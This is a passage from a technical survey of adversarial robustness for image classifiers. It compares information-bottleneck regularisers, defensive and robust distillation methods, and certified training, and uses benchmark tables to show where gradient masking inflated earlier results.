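$$I(X;Z\,|\,Y) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\ln\frac{p(z\,|\,x)}{q(z\,|\,y)}\Big]$$

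*CEB Improves Model Robustness* (Fischer and Alemi, 2020) tests a version in which both distributions are Gaussian with a variance of 1. The bound is then half the squared distance between the image's mean representation and a learned centre for its class. CEB pulls each image towards others of its own class, while VIB pulls all images towards one point, which works against separating the classes. During training, CEB adds noise to the second-to-last layer.

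Fischer and Alemi trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 without any attacked images. They write the weight $\beta/(1-\beta)$ as $e^{-\rho}$, so a lower $\rho$ means stronger compression. Clean accuracy was between 93.9% and 95.1%. Under PGD-20 at the usual 8/255 limit, many of the networks were more robust than Mądry's adversarially trained model, which has a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Robustness generally rose as $\rho$ fell. If these results were correct, compression would provide robustness without the usual loss of clean accuracy. But they depended heavily on removing batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal values. With batch normalisation, the CEB models rarely exceeded 10% accuracy under the same type of attack.

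### HBaR and a kernel measure of dependence

*Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2021) avoids estimating mutual information by using the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC relies on kernels, which are functions that score how similar two items are. A Gaussian kernel, for example, gives 1 for identical items and approaches 0 as they move apart. HSIC is high when similar images also have similar representations. With suitable kernels, it is zero only if the image and the representation are independent.

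For a batch of $n$ images, let $K_X$ and $K_Z$ be the tables of similarities between all pairs of images and all pairs of representations. The estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}(X,Z) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(K_X H K_Z H), \qquad H = \mathbf{I} - \tfrac1n \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

where $H$ subtracts the averages and $\mathrm{tr}$ sums the diagonal of the resulting matrix. The method, HBaR (HSIC bottleneck as regulariser), adds two such terms for every layer $Z_j$ to the usual loss $L$:

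$$L + \sum_j \big[\lambda_x\,\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z_j) - \lambda_y\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Y,Z_j)\big]$$

This requires no critic, added noise or model of the representation's distribution. HSIC also stays finite for a deterministic network, where mutual information can be infinite.

In exchange, HBaR loses the properties that make mutual information meaningful. HSIC is not measured in nats, so we cannot compare it with the 2.303 nats of the CIFAR-10 label or use it in Fano's inequality. It also depends on the kernel's width and the scale of the representation. If the width is fixed, multiplying every output by a tiny constant makes the kernel's value nearly the same for every pair of representations, so HSIC falls almost to zero even though the mutual information is unchanged.

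Wang and colleagues chose a large kernel width, $5\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ dimensions. If the values have a variance of about 1, the standard Gaussian kernel gives two random items a similarity of about $e^{-0.04} = 0.96$. The kernel is almost linear in squared distance when its values are this close to 1, so HSIC mostly measures linear dependence.

Wang and colleagues support the method with two theorems. The first states that a constant multiple of HSIC is an upper bound on the variance of the network's output. The second states that, for Gaussian inputs, it is also an upper bound on the average change an attacker can cause. A counterexample shows that the first cannot hold with fixed constants. Suppose the input is one Gaussian number $x$ and the network outputs $\cos(kx)$. As $k$ grows, nearby inputs receive unrelated outputs, so HSIC falls towards zero, but the variance of the output stays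 near 0.5. Shifting the input by only $\pi/k$ reverses the output's sign.

The first proof wrongly treats all bounded continuous functions as equally easy for the kernel to represent, and the second proof reuses this step. A model can therefore have low HSIC and still be extremely sensitive to small perturbations.

### Is the information that attackers use surplus?

The argument for compression as a defence is that an image contains far more information than its label, and that adversarial perturbations exploit the surplus. A bottleneck that removes the surplus should therefore increase robustness. Fischer presents this as a hypothesis to test by experiment. He expects a compressed representation to weight each feature by its importance for the label, so that an attacker would have to change a fragile feature much more, perhaps beyond the permitted limit.

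The earlier example with two features shows a gap in this argument. Features A and B both equal the label on clean data, but only B is open to attack. A representation that contains A, B, or both has one bit of information about the label and one bit about the image, because the second feature adds nothing on clean data. All three representations therefore score $1-\beta$ bits. Their surplus $I(X;Z\,|\,Y)$ is also zero, so CEB cannot distinguish them either. An attacker who flips B exploits information about the label, which the bottleneck is designed to keep.

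The scores differ if one feature is more reliable than the other. If B matches the label only 90% of the time, B alone scores $0.53-\beta$ bits and both together score $1-1.47\beta$, so A alone scores best. It does so because it is more accurate on clean data, and its resistance to attack does not affect the score.

*A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, 2021) tested a similar case with two features. The sign of the first always gave the label, and its values ranged up to 10 in either direction. The sign of the second matched the label 90% of the time, and its values lay between −1 and 1. The VIB classifier relied partly on the second feature, so shifting that feature by 1 was enough to make it misclassify inputs. The theoretical objective favoured the first feature, but training did not reach that solution.

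In other cases the fragile information predicts the label more reliably. Korshunova and colleagues also used an example from Tsipras and colleagues in which one robust feature matches the label 95% of the time. Another hundred features are individually noisy but together predict the label with 99.9% accuracy, and a modest shift in each one reverses their combined prediction. A one-bit representation scores $0.985-\beta$ bits when it is read from the hundred fragile features and $0.714-\beta$ when it is read from the robust one, so the bottleneck favours the fragile features. VIB was still more robust than a linear classifier in this experiment, but only when its noise remained on during testing, a result that the objective alone does not explain.

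Even when the information really is surplus, a bound on $I(X;Z)$, which is an average over clean images, does not limit how quickly the representation changes between them. With a fixed amount of noise added, $\cos(kx)$ carries almost the same information about $x$ for every large $k$, but the perturbation of $x$ needed to flip its sign shrinks as $k$ grows. Unlike TRADES, a bottleneck does not penalise such changes directly.

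### Bottlenecks without adversarial training

Korshunova and colleagues, who include Alemi, re-examined VIB and CEB with stronger attacks. They first used the fast gradient sign attack, which takes a single step. On MNIST, VIB appeared much more robust than an ordinary network, even when the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. But changes of that size can turn every image the same shade of grey, so no classifier should do better than the 10% expected by chance. Accuracy above 10% meant that the gradients were leading the attack in the wrong direction.

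They then attacked the VIB models with 40-step PGD at a limit of 0.2 and repeated the attack from different random starting points. Robust accuracy fell to zero as the number of restarts increased. At a limit of 0.1, VIB was less robust than the undefended network when the attack used enough restarts.

On CIFAR-10, Korshunova and colleagues trained ten networks with different random seeds for each setting. With a single run of PGD-20, even some undefended networks scored higher than the 45.8% of Mądry's adversarially trained model. These undefended networks had trained for 1,000 epochs without regularisation, which probably made them so confident that the cross-entropy gradients nearly vanished.

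Next, they ran APGD with both of AutoAttack's loss functions, at 100 steps and five restarts each. They then ran MultiTargeted, which targets different wrong classes in turn, at 200 steps and ten restarts.

The undefended networks fell to 0% accuracy. The CEB models varied widely between seeds. The best kept 15.8%, which is an upper bound on its robust accuracy, and had a clean accuracy above 90%. Its loss was almost flat around the test images, so attacks on the cross-entropy had little gradient to follow. Korshunova and colleagues conclude that gradient masking had inflated the earlier results. They leave open whether CEB gives any real robustness, since some models did significantly better than the undefended ones.

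HBaR shows a similar contrast between attacks. Wang and colleagues removed parts of its loss in turn and trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without attacked images. The HSIC values are for the last hidden layer, on the paper's own scale:

| Loss | HSIC with image | HSIC with label | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 3.45 | 4.76 | 95.32% | 8.57% |
| Cross-entropy and label term | 43.71 | 8.93 | 95.50% | 1.90% |
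| Cross-entropy and image penalty | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.03% | 10.10% |
| All three | 6.07 | 8.30 | 95.35% | 34.85% |

HBaR raised accuracy under PGD-20 by 26 points without reducing clean accuracy. But its last layer depended more on the image than the ordinary network's did, so lower dependence cannot explain the improvement over cross-entropy. The penalty is important when the label term is present, although on its own it removed all information, including information about the label.

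Kuang and colleagues later tested HBaR and CEB on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack. Without adversarial training, both had 0% robust accuracy. The difference between 34.85% and 0% is far larger than any gain these methods show with adversarial training, and gradient masking would produce such a difference. Wang and colleagues themselves describe HBaR's robustness without adversarial training as modest.

Fischer and Alemi have stronger evidence that CEB helps with ordinary image damage such as noise and blur. On a standard set of CIFAR-10 corruptions, the model with strong compression ($\rho = 0$) had an error score of 52.0, compared with 61.2 for weak compression ($\rho = 5$), where lower is better. Gradient masking can't affect this comparison because the corruptions don't depend on the network. The training augmentation included brightness and contrast changes, which are also in the test, but it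 was the same for both models. CEB may therefore help with accidental damage even if it doesn't stop an attacker.

### Bottlenecks added to adversarial training

The other defence of bottlenecks is that they complement adversarial training. Wang and colleagues apply HBaR's two terms to the clean images and use attacked images only for the main loss. Kuang and colleagues compared three bottleneck methods under adversarial training on ResNet-18, including InfoAT (2022), which uses the bottleneck principle to find training images that are easy to attack and give them more influence. The accuracies below are percentages:

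| Method | CIFAR-10 clean, best checkpoint | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack, best | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack, last | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 82.97 | 47.73 | 41.58 | 24.01 |
| TRADES | 83.74 | 49.58 | 47.02 | 25.27 |
| CEB | 82.87 | 48.87 | 45.85 | 25.36 |
| HBaR | 84.13 | 49.77 | 48.64 | 26.62 |
| InfoAT | 83.17 | 49.92 | 49.67 | 26.76 |

At the best checkpoint on CIFAR-10, the three methods gain between 1.1 and 2.2 points over standard adversarial training. Compared with TRADES, CEB is 0.7 points worse, while HBaR and InfoAT are 0.2 and 0.3 points better. Differences this small could easily come from the random seed. On CIFAR-100, HBaR and InfoAT gain more over TRADES, about 1.4 points.

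Gradient masking is less of a concern here because the attacker with more knowledge of the model succeeded more often, as expected. HBaR classified 53.35% of images correctly under white-box PGD and 56.62% under the black-box Square Attack.

The gains are much larger at the last checkpoint, where HBaR beats standard adversarial training by 7.1 points and InfoAT beats it by 8.1. Both methods lose little accuracy late in training, so their main benefit may be to reduce robust overfitting. Stopping standard adversarial training early recovers most of that benefit.

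Wang and colleagues' own experiments, each averaged over five runs, also show small gains in accuracy under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, HBaR raised the accuracy of standard adversarial training from 43.42% to 44.46%, but that of TRADES only from 49.38% to 49.43%. With the larger WideResNet-28-10, it raised TRADES from 52.71% to 53.53%. Most of their gains exceed two standard deviations, and clean accuracy usually stayed the same or rose. These are last-epoch results, so they too may partly reflect a reduction in robust overfitting.

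Wang and colleagues tested compression more directly in an ablation on the larger network, again with TRADES. With only the image penalty, accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 45.33%, more than seven points below plain TRADES, and clean accuracy fell from 85.66% to 80.19%. With only the label term, accuracy under AutoAttack was 51.50%. Compression alone therefore made the network less robust, and the small improvement appeared only with both terms.

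### IB-RAR and MIMIR

Xu, Perin and Picek (2023), in *IB-RAR*, start from almost the same loss as HBaR:

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \alpha \sum_l I(X,T_l) - \beta \sum_l I(Y,T_l)$$

Here $T_l$ is the output of layer $l$, and they compute HSIC in place of each $I$. They make two changes. They sum only over layers that improved robustness when regularised on their own, and they mask out the 5% of channels in the last convolutional layer that depend least on the label.

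Without adversarial training, choosing the layers in this way raised VGG16's accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 from 25.61% to 35.86%. With standard adversarial training, IB-RAR raised accuracy under PGD from 42.45% to 45.09% and clean accuracy from 75.02% to 76.22%.

IB-RAR's main comparisons use individual attacks instead of AutoAttack, and some were weak. On ResNet-18, the Carlini–Wagner attack reduced the baseline's accuracy only from 75.05% to 74.09%. The largest gains, on CIFAR-100, are over a baseline with 9.74% accuracy under ten-step PGD. Wang and colleagues reached 26.05% with the same architecture, training method and number of attack steps, more than IB-RAR's best result of 23.44%. Given the findings on VIB and CEB, the result without adversarial training in particular needs confirmation under AutoAttack.

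MIMIR, a pre-training method for vision transformers, trains a model to reconstruct a clean image from a masked and attacked one, and adds the penalty $\lambda I(x+\delta; z)$ to the reconstruction error. Xu and colleagues justify the penalty with Fano's inequality, which implies that if the representation $z$ contains little information about the attacked image, an ordinary classifier must often assign different classes to that image and its reconstruction. They take this as a sign that the attack no longer affects the reconstruction. But if $z$ contained no information at all and there were ten equally common classes, the two predictions would differ 90% of the time by chance. The inequality doesn't guarantee that the reconstruction is classified correctly, so MIMIR relies on the reconstruction error to preserve the image's content.

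A simpler version of their argument assumes that the image and the perturbation are independent, so the penalty splits into $I(x;z) + I(\delta;z)$. The attack computes the perturbation from the image, so this assumption fails in the same way as the approximation behind NAMID.

MIMIR's results are nevertheless the strongest among these methods, and they include tests against AutoAttack. On ImageNet at the 4/255 limit, Xu and colleagues compared it with earlier transformers matched in size and in the number of epochs and attack steps used in the final adversarial training. MIMIR raised the small transformer's robust accuracy from 44.04% to 46.10% and its clean accuracy from 69.22% to 71.00%. It raised the larger transformer's robust accuracy from 50.30% to 54.28% and its clean accuracy from 74.10% to 76.32%. Xu and colleagues also designed an attack that includes the information penalty in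 its objective, and they report that MIMIR withstands it.

These comparisons measure the whole pre-training method, so they do not show how much of the gain comes from the information penalty.

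## Robust soft labels and how a student is trained on them

Mutual-information methods add a term to the training loss, whereas distillation changes the training labels. The first well-known defence based on distillation failed because its apparent robustness came from gradient masking.

### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a teacher on ordinary labelled images, then trained a student with the same architecture on the teacher's probabilities at a high temperature. On one network, this cut the success rate of an attack from 95% to less than 0.5%. They attributed the drop to the gradients that the attack relied on, which distillation had reduced by a factor of $10^{30}$.

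*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) traced the effect to the size of the logits. Suppose training divides the student's logits by a temperature of 20, and the leading class is ahead by 5 after the division. The gap before division is therefore 100. At test time the temperature returns to 1, so the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is about $e^{-100}$, or $4\times10^{-44}$, compared with 0.007 for a gap of 5. Dividing the logits by 20 again restores the gradient without changing the network's decisions.

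Carlini and Wagner shrank the logits in this way and made two other minor changes to a standard attack. The attack then made the network predict the wrong class they had chosen for 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. In the same month, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) reported that the defence worked against two existing gradient-based attacks. The two findings are compatible because an attack that does not correct for the size of the logits fails. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) then introduced three new attacks that succeeded every time, with or without distillation.

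Defensive distillation trains both the teacher and the student only on clean images. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) confirmed that this gives no robustness. Two students of a normally trained ResNet-18 had clean accuracies of 94.92% and 93.53%, and both scored 0% under PGD-20. Later methods start from an adversarially trained teacher and train the student on attacked images. Researchers have also tested them with AutoAttack, which large logits do not defeat.

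### Four targets for one image

Label smoothing moves a fixed share of the hard label's probability to the other classes, divided evenly, so every photograph of a cat gets the same label. Soft labels from a teacher model differ from one photograph to the next. They are called natural if the teacher was trained normally and robust if it was trained adversarially. In both cases the teacher's input is usually the clean photograph, even when the student's is an attacked version.

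For example, take a photograph of a cat and three possible classes: cat, dog and truck. Suppose the student gives the attacked photograph probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. With invented but plausible labels, the results are:

| Target | Label (cat, dog, truck) | Cross-entropy | Entropy of the label | KL divergence | Gradient on the logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1, 0, 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | −0.50, 0.40, 0.10 |
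| Smoothed | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.785 | 0.394 | 0.390 | −0.40, 0.35, 0.05 |
| Natural soft | 0.98, 0.015, 0.005 | 0.705 | 0.109 | 0.595 | −0.48, 0.385, 0.095 |
| Robust soft | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.829 | 0.746 | 0.083 | −0.20, 0.15, 0.05 |

The gradient for each class's logit is the student's probability minus the label's. Training moves the logits the opposite way, so all four labels raise the logit for cat and lower the other two. The robust label changes the logits least because the student's output is already close to it. Its cross-entropy is still the highest of the four, but most of that is the label's own entropy, which the student cannot reduce.

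If the student becomes more confident and its output reaches 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, training on the hard label still raises the logit for cat, but training on the robust label now lowers it.

### ARD

Goldblum and colleagues first tried distilling a robust teacher on clean images alone. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 teacher scored 44.46% under PGD-20, and a student with the same architecture scored 40.13%. But the result depended heavily on the teacher. A much larger teacher trained with TRADES scored 56.61%, but its student, the small network MobileNetV2, scored only 21.69%.

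Mixing hard labels with the soft labels reduced the student's robustness but raised its clean accuracy. With the ResNet-18 teacher and a MobileNetV2 student, giving the hard labels a weight of 1% reduced accuracy under PGD-20 from 38.21% to 28.36%, and a weight of 5% reduced it to 9.65%. Clean accuracy rose from 76.86% without hard labels to 91.58% at a weight of 5%.

Distillation on clean images does even worse under AutoAttack. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) used a seven-layer network for both teacher and student on CIFAR-10. With perturbations limited to 8/255, the teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack was 42.48%, and that of a student trained on clean images was 0.52%. A student trained on attacked images, with the same teacher's outputs on the clean versions as targets, scored 41.64%.

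Goldblum and colleagues' full method, adversarially robust distillation (ARD), also trains the student on attacked images. Let $S$ and $T$ be the output probabilities of the student and the teacher, with a superscript $\tau$ where a temperature applies. The loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y, S^\tau(x)\big) + \alpha\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T^\tau(x)\,\|\,S^\tau(x')\big), \qquad x' = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathrm{CE}\big(y, S(x')\big)$$

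In each training step, PGD perturbs the image to lower the student's probability for the correct class. The weight update then moves the student's output on the attacked image towards the teacher's output on the clean image. The factor $\tau^2$ compensates for the smaller gradients that result from dividing the logits by the temperature $\tau$. Goldblum and colleagues used a temperature of 30 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on CIFAR-100. They usually set $\alpha = 1$, which removes the hard label from the loss and leaves it only in the attack.

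With ResNet-18 as both teacher and student, ARD raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 44.46% to 51.21% and clean accuracy from 76.54% to 79.49%. Part of this gain may come from a weak teacher. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) reports that standard adversarial training of the same architecture reached 83.38% clean accuracy and 49.11% under a 20-step PGD attack. Under AutoAttack, the same paper reports 49.19% for ARD, 45.83% for standard adversarial training and 49.23% for TRADES.

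### RSLAD

Zi and colleagues' own method, robust soft label adversarial distillation (RSLAD), removes the hard label altogether:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x')\big), \qquad x' = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x')\big)$$

Robust soft labels replace hard ones in two places, the term for clean images and the attack. The temperature is 1, because Zi and colleagues found that robust labels made a higher one unnecessary. One of their equations prints $S(x)$ for $S(x')$ in the attack, which would leave nothing to maximise, but their table of losses has the correct form. That table compares several methods by the targets they use:

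| Method | Target for the clean image | Target for the attacked image | What the attack moves the output away from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | None | Hard label | Hard label |
| TRADES | Hard label | The network's own output on the clean image | The same output |
| ARD | Hard label (unused if $\alpha=1$) | Robust soft label | Hard label |
| RSLAD | Robust soft label | Robust soft label | Robust soft label |

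Zi and colleagues regard TRADES as distillation in which the network is its own teacher, and they attribute part of its advantage over standard adversarial training to this self-distillation.

RSLAD also changes the attack. ARD's attack is always designed to lower the probability of the correct class, while RSLAD's is designed to increase any disagreement with the teacher, including overconfidence. In the example above, the student gives cat a probability of 0.80 and the robust label gives it 0.70, so a small step that raises the student's probability further also raises the loss. Some of RSLAD's training images may therefore make the student more confident in the right answer.

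On CIFAR-10, Zi and colleagues used RSLAD to distill a large network trained with TRADES, which scored 53.08% under AutoAttack, into a ResNet-18. The student scored 51.49%, 2.3 points more than with ARD. Its clean accuracy was 83.38%, the same as with standard adversarial training and 0.55 points lower than with ARD. On CIFAR-100, RSLAD's lead over ARD under AutoAttack was smaller, at 26.70% against 25.65%, and its clean accuracy was 2.9 points below ARD's. RSLAD also showed little robust overfitting. Its AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 0.17 points from the best checkpoint to the last, compared with 2.19 for standard adversarial training.

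The lead over ARD has several sources. RSLAD trained for 300 epochs and ARD for 200, so Zi and colleagues also ran ARD for 300 and then swapped the parts of the two methods:

| Training loss | Attack | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | ARD | 84.40% | 49.70% |
| ARD | RSLAD | 84.70% | 50.35% |
| RSLAD | ARD | 84.44% | 49.94% |
| RSLAD | RSLAD | 83.38% | 51.49% |

Longer training accounts for about half a point of the 2.3-point gain. Each replacement alone adds less than a point, while the two together add 1.8 points and reduce clean accuracy by one point.

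Goldblum and colleagues had tried similar changes without success. Adding a distillation term for clean images raised clean accuracy slightly but sharply reduced robustness, and using a KL-divergence attack lowered clean accuracy without making the student more robust. They used a much higher temperature, which may explain why their results differ. The benefit of removing the last hard labels is therefore fairly small and may depend on the other settings.

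### Equivalence with adversarial training on soft labels

Melis and colleagues prove that the distillation term for attacked images amounts to adversarial training with a different label. Hold the attacked image and the teacher's output fixed, and write $p = T(x)$ for the label and $q = S(x')$ for the student's output. The KL divergence is the cross-entropy minus the label's entropy $H(p)$, which does not depend on the student, so the two losses differ only by a constant. For the robust label in the cat example, 0.083 is 0.829 minus 0.746. A constant has no effect on the gradient. Using the derivative of the softmax, $\partial q_j/\partial z_i = q_j(\mathbf{1}_{i=j} - q_i)$, where $\mathbf{1}_{i=j}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise, both losses give

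$$-\sum_j \frac{p_j}{q_j}\, q_j\big(\mathbf{1}_{i=j} - q_i\big) = q_i - p_i$$

because the label's probabilities sum to 1. With identical gradients, the two losses produce identical updates.

The same argument applies to RSLAD's attack. The teacher receives only the clean image, so $H(p)$ is the same for every perturbation, and any perturbation that maximises the KL divergence also maximises the cross-entropy. TRADES is different because its target is the network's own output, whose entropy changes as the network trains.

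The proof also requires the teacher's distribution to come first in the KL divergence, as in the formulas above. Goldblum and colleagues and Zi and colleagues both write the student's first, probably because common software takes the arguments in that order. If the divergence were actually computed with the student's distribution first, the loss would include the student's entropy and the equivalence would fail.

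The teacher therefore affects the student only through the numbers in the label. Goldblum and colleagues point out that one could compute the teacher's logits in advance and store them. So any advantage of a robust teacher in ARD or RSLAD must come from how its labels differ from other labels.

Melis and colleagues show that the distillation loss is lowest when the gap between the logits of classes $i$ and $j$ is $\ln(p_i/p_j)$. For the robust label in the example, the gap between cat and dog should be $\ln(0.70/0.25) = 1.03$. With a hard label, a larger gap always lowers the loss, so no finite gap is optimal. Melis and colleagues suggest that a finite target makes the training objective smoother. But smoothed and natural soft labels also have finite targets (2.89 and 4.18 in the example), so this property cannot explain why robust labels would do better than other soft labels.

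### Certified robustness

AutoAttack can only show that an image is vulnerable, while a verifier tries to prove that no permitted perturbation changes the prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust, so it is a lower bound on true robust accuracy.

Adversarially trained networks are usually too complex for these proofs. Training for certification therefore often uses interval bound propagation (IBP), which replaces each pixel with the range of values the attacker may give it and calculates the range of every later value in the network. The final ranges give an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but the bound is loose because IBP ignores how values depend on each other. For example, if two units always have the same value, between 0.4 and 0.6, IBP puts their difference between −0.2 and 0.2, although it is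 always zero.

Melis and colleagues combine this bound with distillation in a method called AD-CERT:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x')\big) + \alpha\,L_{\mathrm{IBP}}$$

An earlier method, MTL-IBP, has the same structure but uses adversarial training with hard labels in the first term. It is the closest available test of the label:

| Dataset and limit | MTL-IBP clean | MTL-IBP certified | AD-CERT clean | AD-CERT certified |
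|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 78.82% | 64.41% | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.28% | 35.41% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 35.97% | 27.73% | 40.06% | 28.19% |

AD-CERT has higher certified accuracy than MTL-IBP in all three settings, but by less than a point. Over three random seeds on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AD-CERT averaged 35.78% (standard deviation 0.15) and MTL-IBP averaged 35.05% (standard deviation 0.90). The four-point gain in clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet is harder to interpret, because Melis and colleagues also tuned other settings there. AD-CERT's results are the best for standard networks, though a specialised architecture called SortNet reaches 40.39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

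The source of the label has little effect in this setting. With a normally trained teacher in place of the robust one, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell only from 35.85% to 35.37%. The IBP term has half the weight in that experiment and uses the hard label, which probably reduces the teacher's influence. Adding RSLAD's term for clean images reduced certified accuracy by 0.6 points on average.

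Certification also lowers clean accuracy much more than adversarial training does. At 8/255, the CIFAR-10 teacher had a clean accuracy of 73.55% and a certified accuracy of roughly zero. Its student had a certified accuracy of 35.84%, but its clean accuracy was almost 20 points lower than the teacher's.

### Comparing the four labels

Two papers changed the type of label and kept the rest of the method the same, both with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Zi and colleagues used the RSLAD loss. Kuang and colleagues used a similar loss that also matches the student's features to a teacher's, and theirs is the only one of the two comparisons to include hard labels. The figures are for the best checkpoints:

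| Label | Zi and colleagues, clean | Zi and colleagues, AutoAttack | Kuang and colleagues, clean | Kuang and colleagues, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | – | – | 85.25% | 48.35% |
| Smoothed | 85.67% | 47.88% | 85.43% | 48.71% |
| Natural soft | 85.02% | 42.87% | 86.38% | 43.79% |
| Robust soft | 83.38% | 51.49% | 83.17% | 52.11% |

Robust soft labels give 8.6 points more AutoAttack accuracy than natural ones in one paper and 8.3 points more in the other, even though both kinds come from a trained network. Label smoothing has a much smaller effect, adding 0.4 points over hard labels in Kuang and colleagues' comparison, which could easily be chance.

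Natural soft labels do 4.6 points worse than hard ones, so the source of a label matters more than its softness. Goldblum and colleagues found the same order under PGD-20. A MobileNetV2 student scored 44.61% with ARD and a normally trained ResNet-18 teacher, 46.90% with adversarial training on hard labels, and 50.22% with ARD and an adversarially trained ResNet-18. In all three papers, students trained on natural labels were still substantially robust, and that robustness must come mostly from training on attacked images.

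Robust teachers are also less confident than natural ones, so the comparisons do not fully separate the effect of the labels' source from the effect of their softness. Neither table includes a stricter control in which the natural teacher's temperature is raised until its labels are as soft as the robust teacher's.

Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the gain. In Kuang and colleagues' table, robust labels improve on hard labels by 3.5 points under PGD and by 3.8 under AutoAttack, a stronger test under which NAMID's gain nearly disappeared. Zi and colleagues also found that RSLAD kept 57.90% accuracy under the black-box Square Attack, more than under any of their iterative white-box attacks, as expected if the gradients are reliable.

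In both papers, the label that gives the most robustness also gives the lowest clean accuracy. In Kuang and colleagues' comparison, clean accuracy is 2.1 points lower than with hard labels and 3.2 points lower than with natural soft labels. In Zi and colleagues' comparison, it is 2.3 points lower than with smoothed labels. Each comparison uses the same training loss for all labels. Compared with standard adversarial training, RSLAD gained 5.7 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at the same clean accuracy.

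## Why robust soft labels help, and when the teacher misleads

The comparisons of label types show that robust soft labels help, but not why. Researchers have proposed three reasons: an attacked image no longer fits its hard label, hard labels make the student overconfident, and the teacher's probabilities show which classes look alike to a network under attack. A robust soft label differs from a hard one in all three respects at once, so the explanations are difficult to separate.

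### Hard labels as label noise

In standard adversarial training, an attacked photograph of a cat keeps its hard label, "cat". Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that this label is partly wrong because the attack makes the image more ambiguous. If the correct label for a group of attacked cat photographs is 0.9 cat and 0.1 other classes, labelling them all "cat" amounts to mislabelling 10% of them. A network that trains for long enough memorises such errors, and Dong and colleagues consider this the cause of robust overfitting.

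They prove a lower bound on the share $p_e$ of wrong labels in the attacked training set. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

$$p_e \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L} \;-\; \frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M$$

Here $q$ is the average probability that the assigned label is correct for a clean image. The constants $L$, $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ describe how quickly that probability changes near an image and how sharply it curves. For small $\epsilon$, the bound rises with the perturbation limit and with the ambiguity of the clean images. But if every clean image has an obvious label, $q$ is 1 and the bound is negative, so the theorem does not show that there is any noise.

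The experiments are more convincing. Dong and colleagues attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, then trained a new network on the results without further attacks. The network clearly overfitted when the perturbation limit was 16/255, but not when the images were unperturbed. Adding random Gaussian noise caused no overfitting even at 80/255, so changing the images is not enough to cause it. However, 16/255 is twice the usual limit, and attacked images may be much less ambiguous at 8/255.

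In adversarial training, robust overfitting disappeared when the perturbation limit was small or when the training set contained only images that an ensemble of networks classified with high probability. Both results fit the explanation. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) gives a reason why a little label noise could matter. In its simplified digit task, networks that memorised wrong labels became vulnerable to attack much faster than they lost clean accuracy.

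Dong and colleagues adversarially train a teacher with the same architecture as the student. The label for an attacked image mixes the teacher's output on that image with the hard label. They choose the temperature and mixing weight that give the lowest cross-entropy on attacked validation images. On CIFAR-10, the method raised AutoAttack accuracy from 47.35% to 49.05% at the best checkpoint and from 41.42% to 48.80% at the last. Clean accuracy at the best checkpoint rose from 82.67% to 84.26%.

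The remedy almost eliminates robust overfitting, but it doesn't prove that label noise was the cause. Choosing a temperature by cross-entropy is also a standard way to correct overconfidence, so the same result would support overconfidence as the cause.

### Overconfidence and class similarities

A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7 should be right about 70% of the time. Wu, Wang and Chen (2024), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, compared the outputs of normally and adversarially trained networks. The adversarially trained network was less confident on images it misclassified and on images from classes it had never seen. Its outputs also changed less under attack. This shows that robustness and calibration occur together, but not that limiting a network's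 confidence makes it robust.

Label smoothing can test whether softness alone helps, since it reduces confidence without adding any information about the image. Li, Yu and colleagues added it to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 in *Soften to Defend* (2024). AutoAttack accuracy rose only from 47.7% to 48.4% at the best checkpoint, but from 40.2% to 44.6% at the last. Softness alone considerably reduces robust overfitting but does little to improve the best robustness a network reaches.

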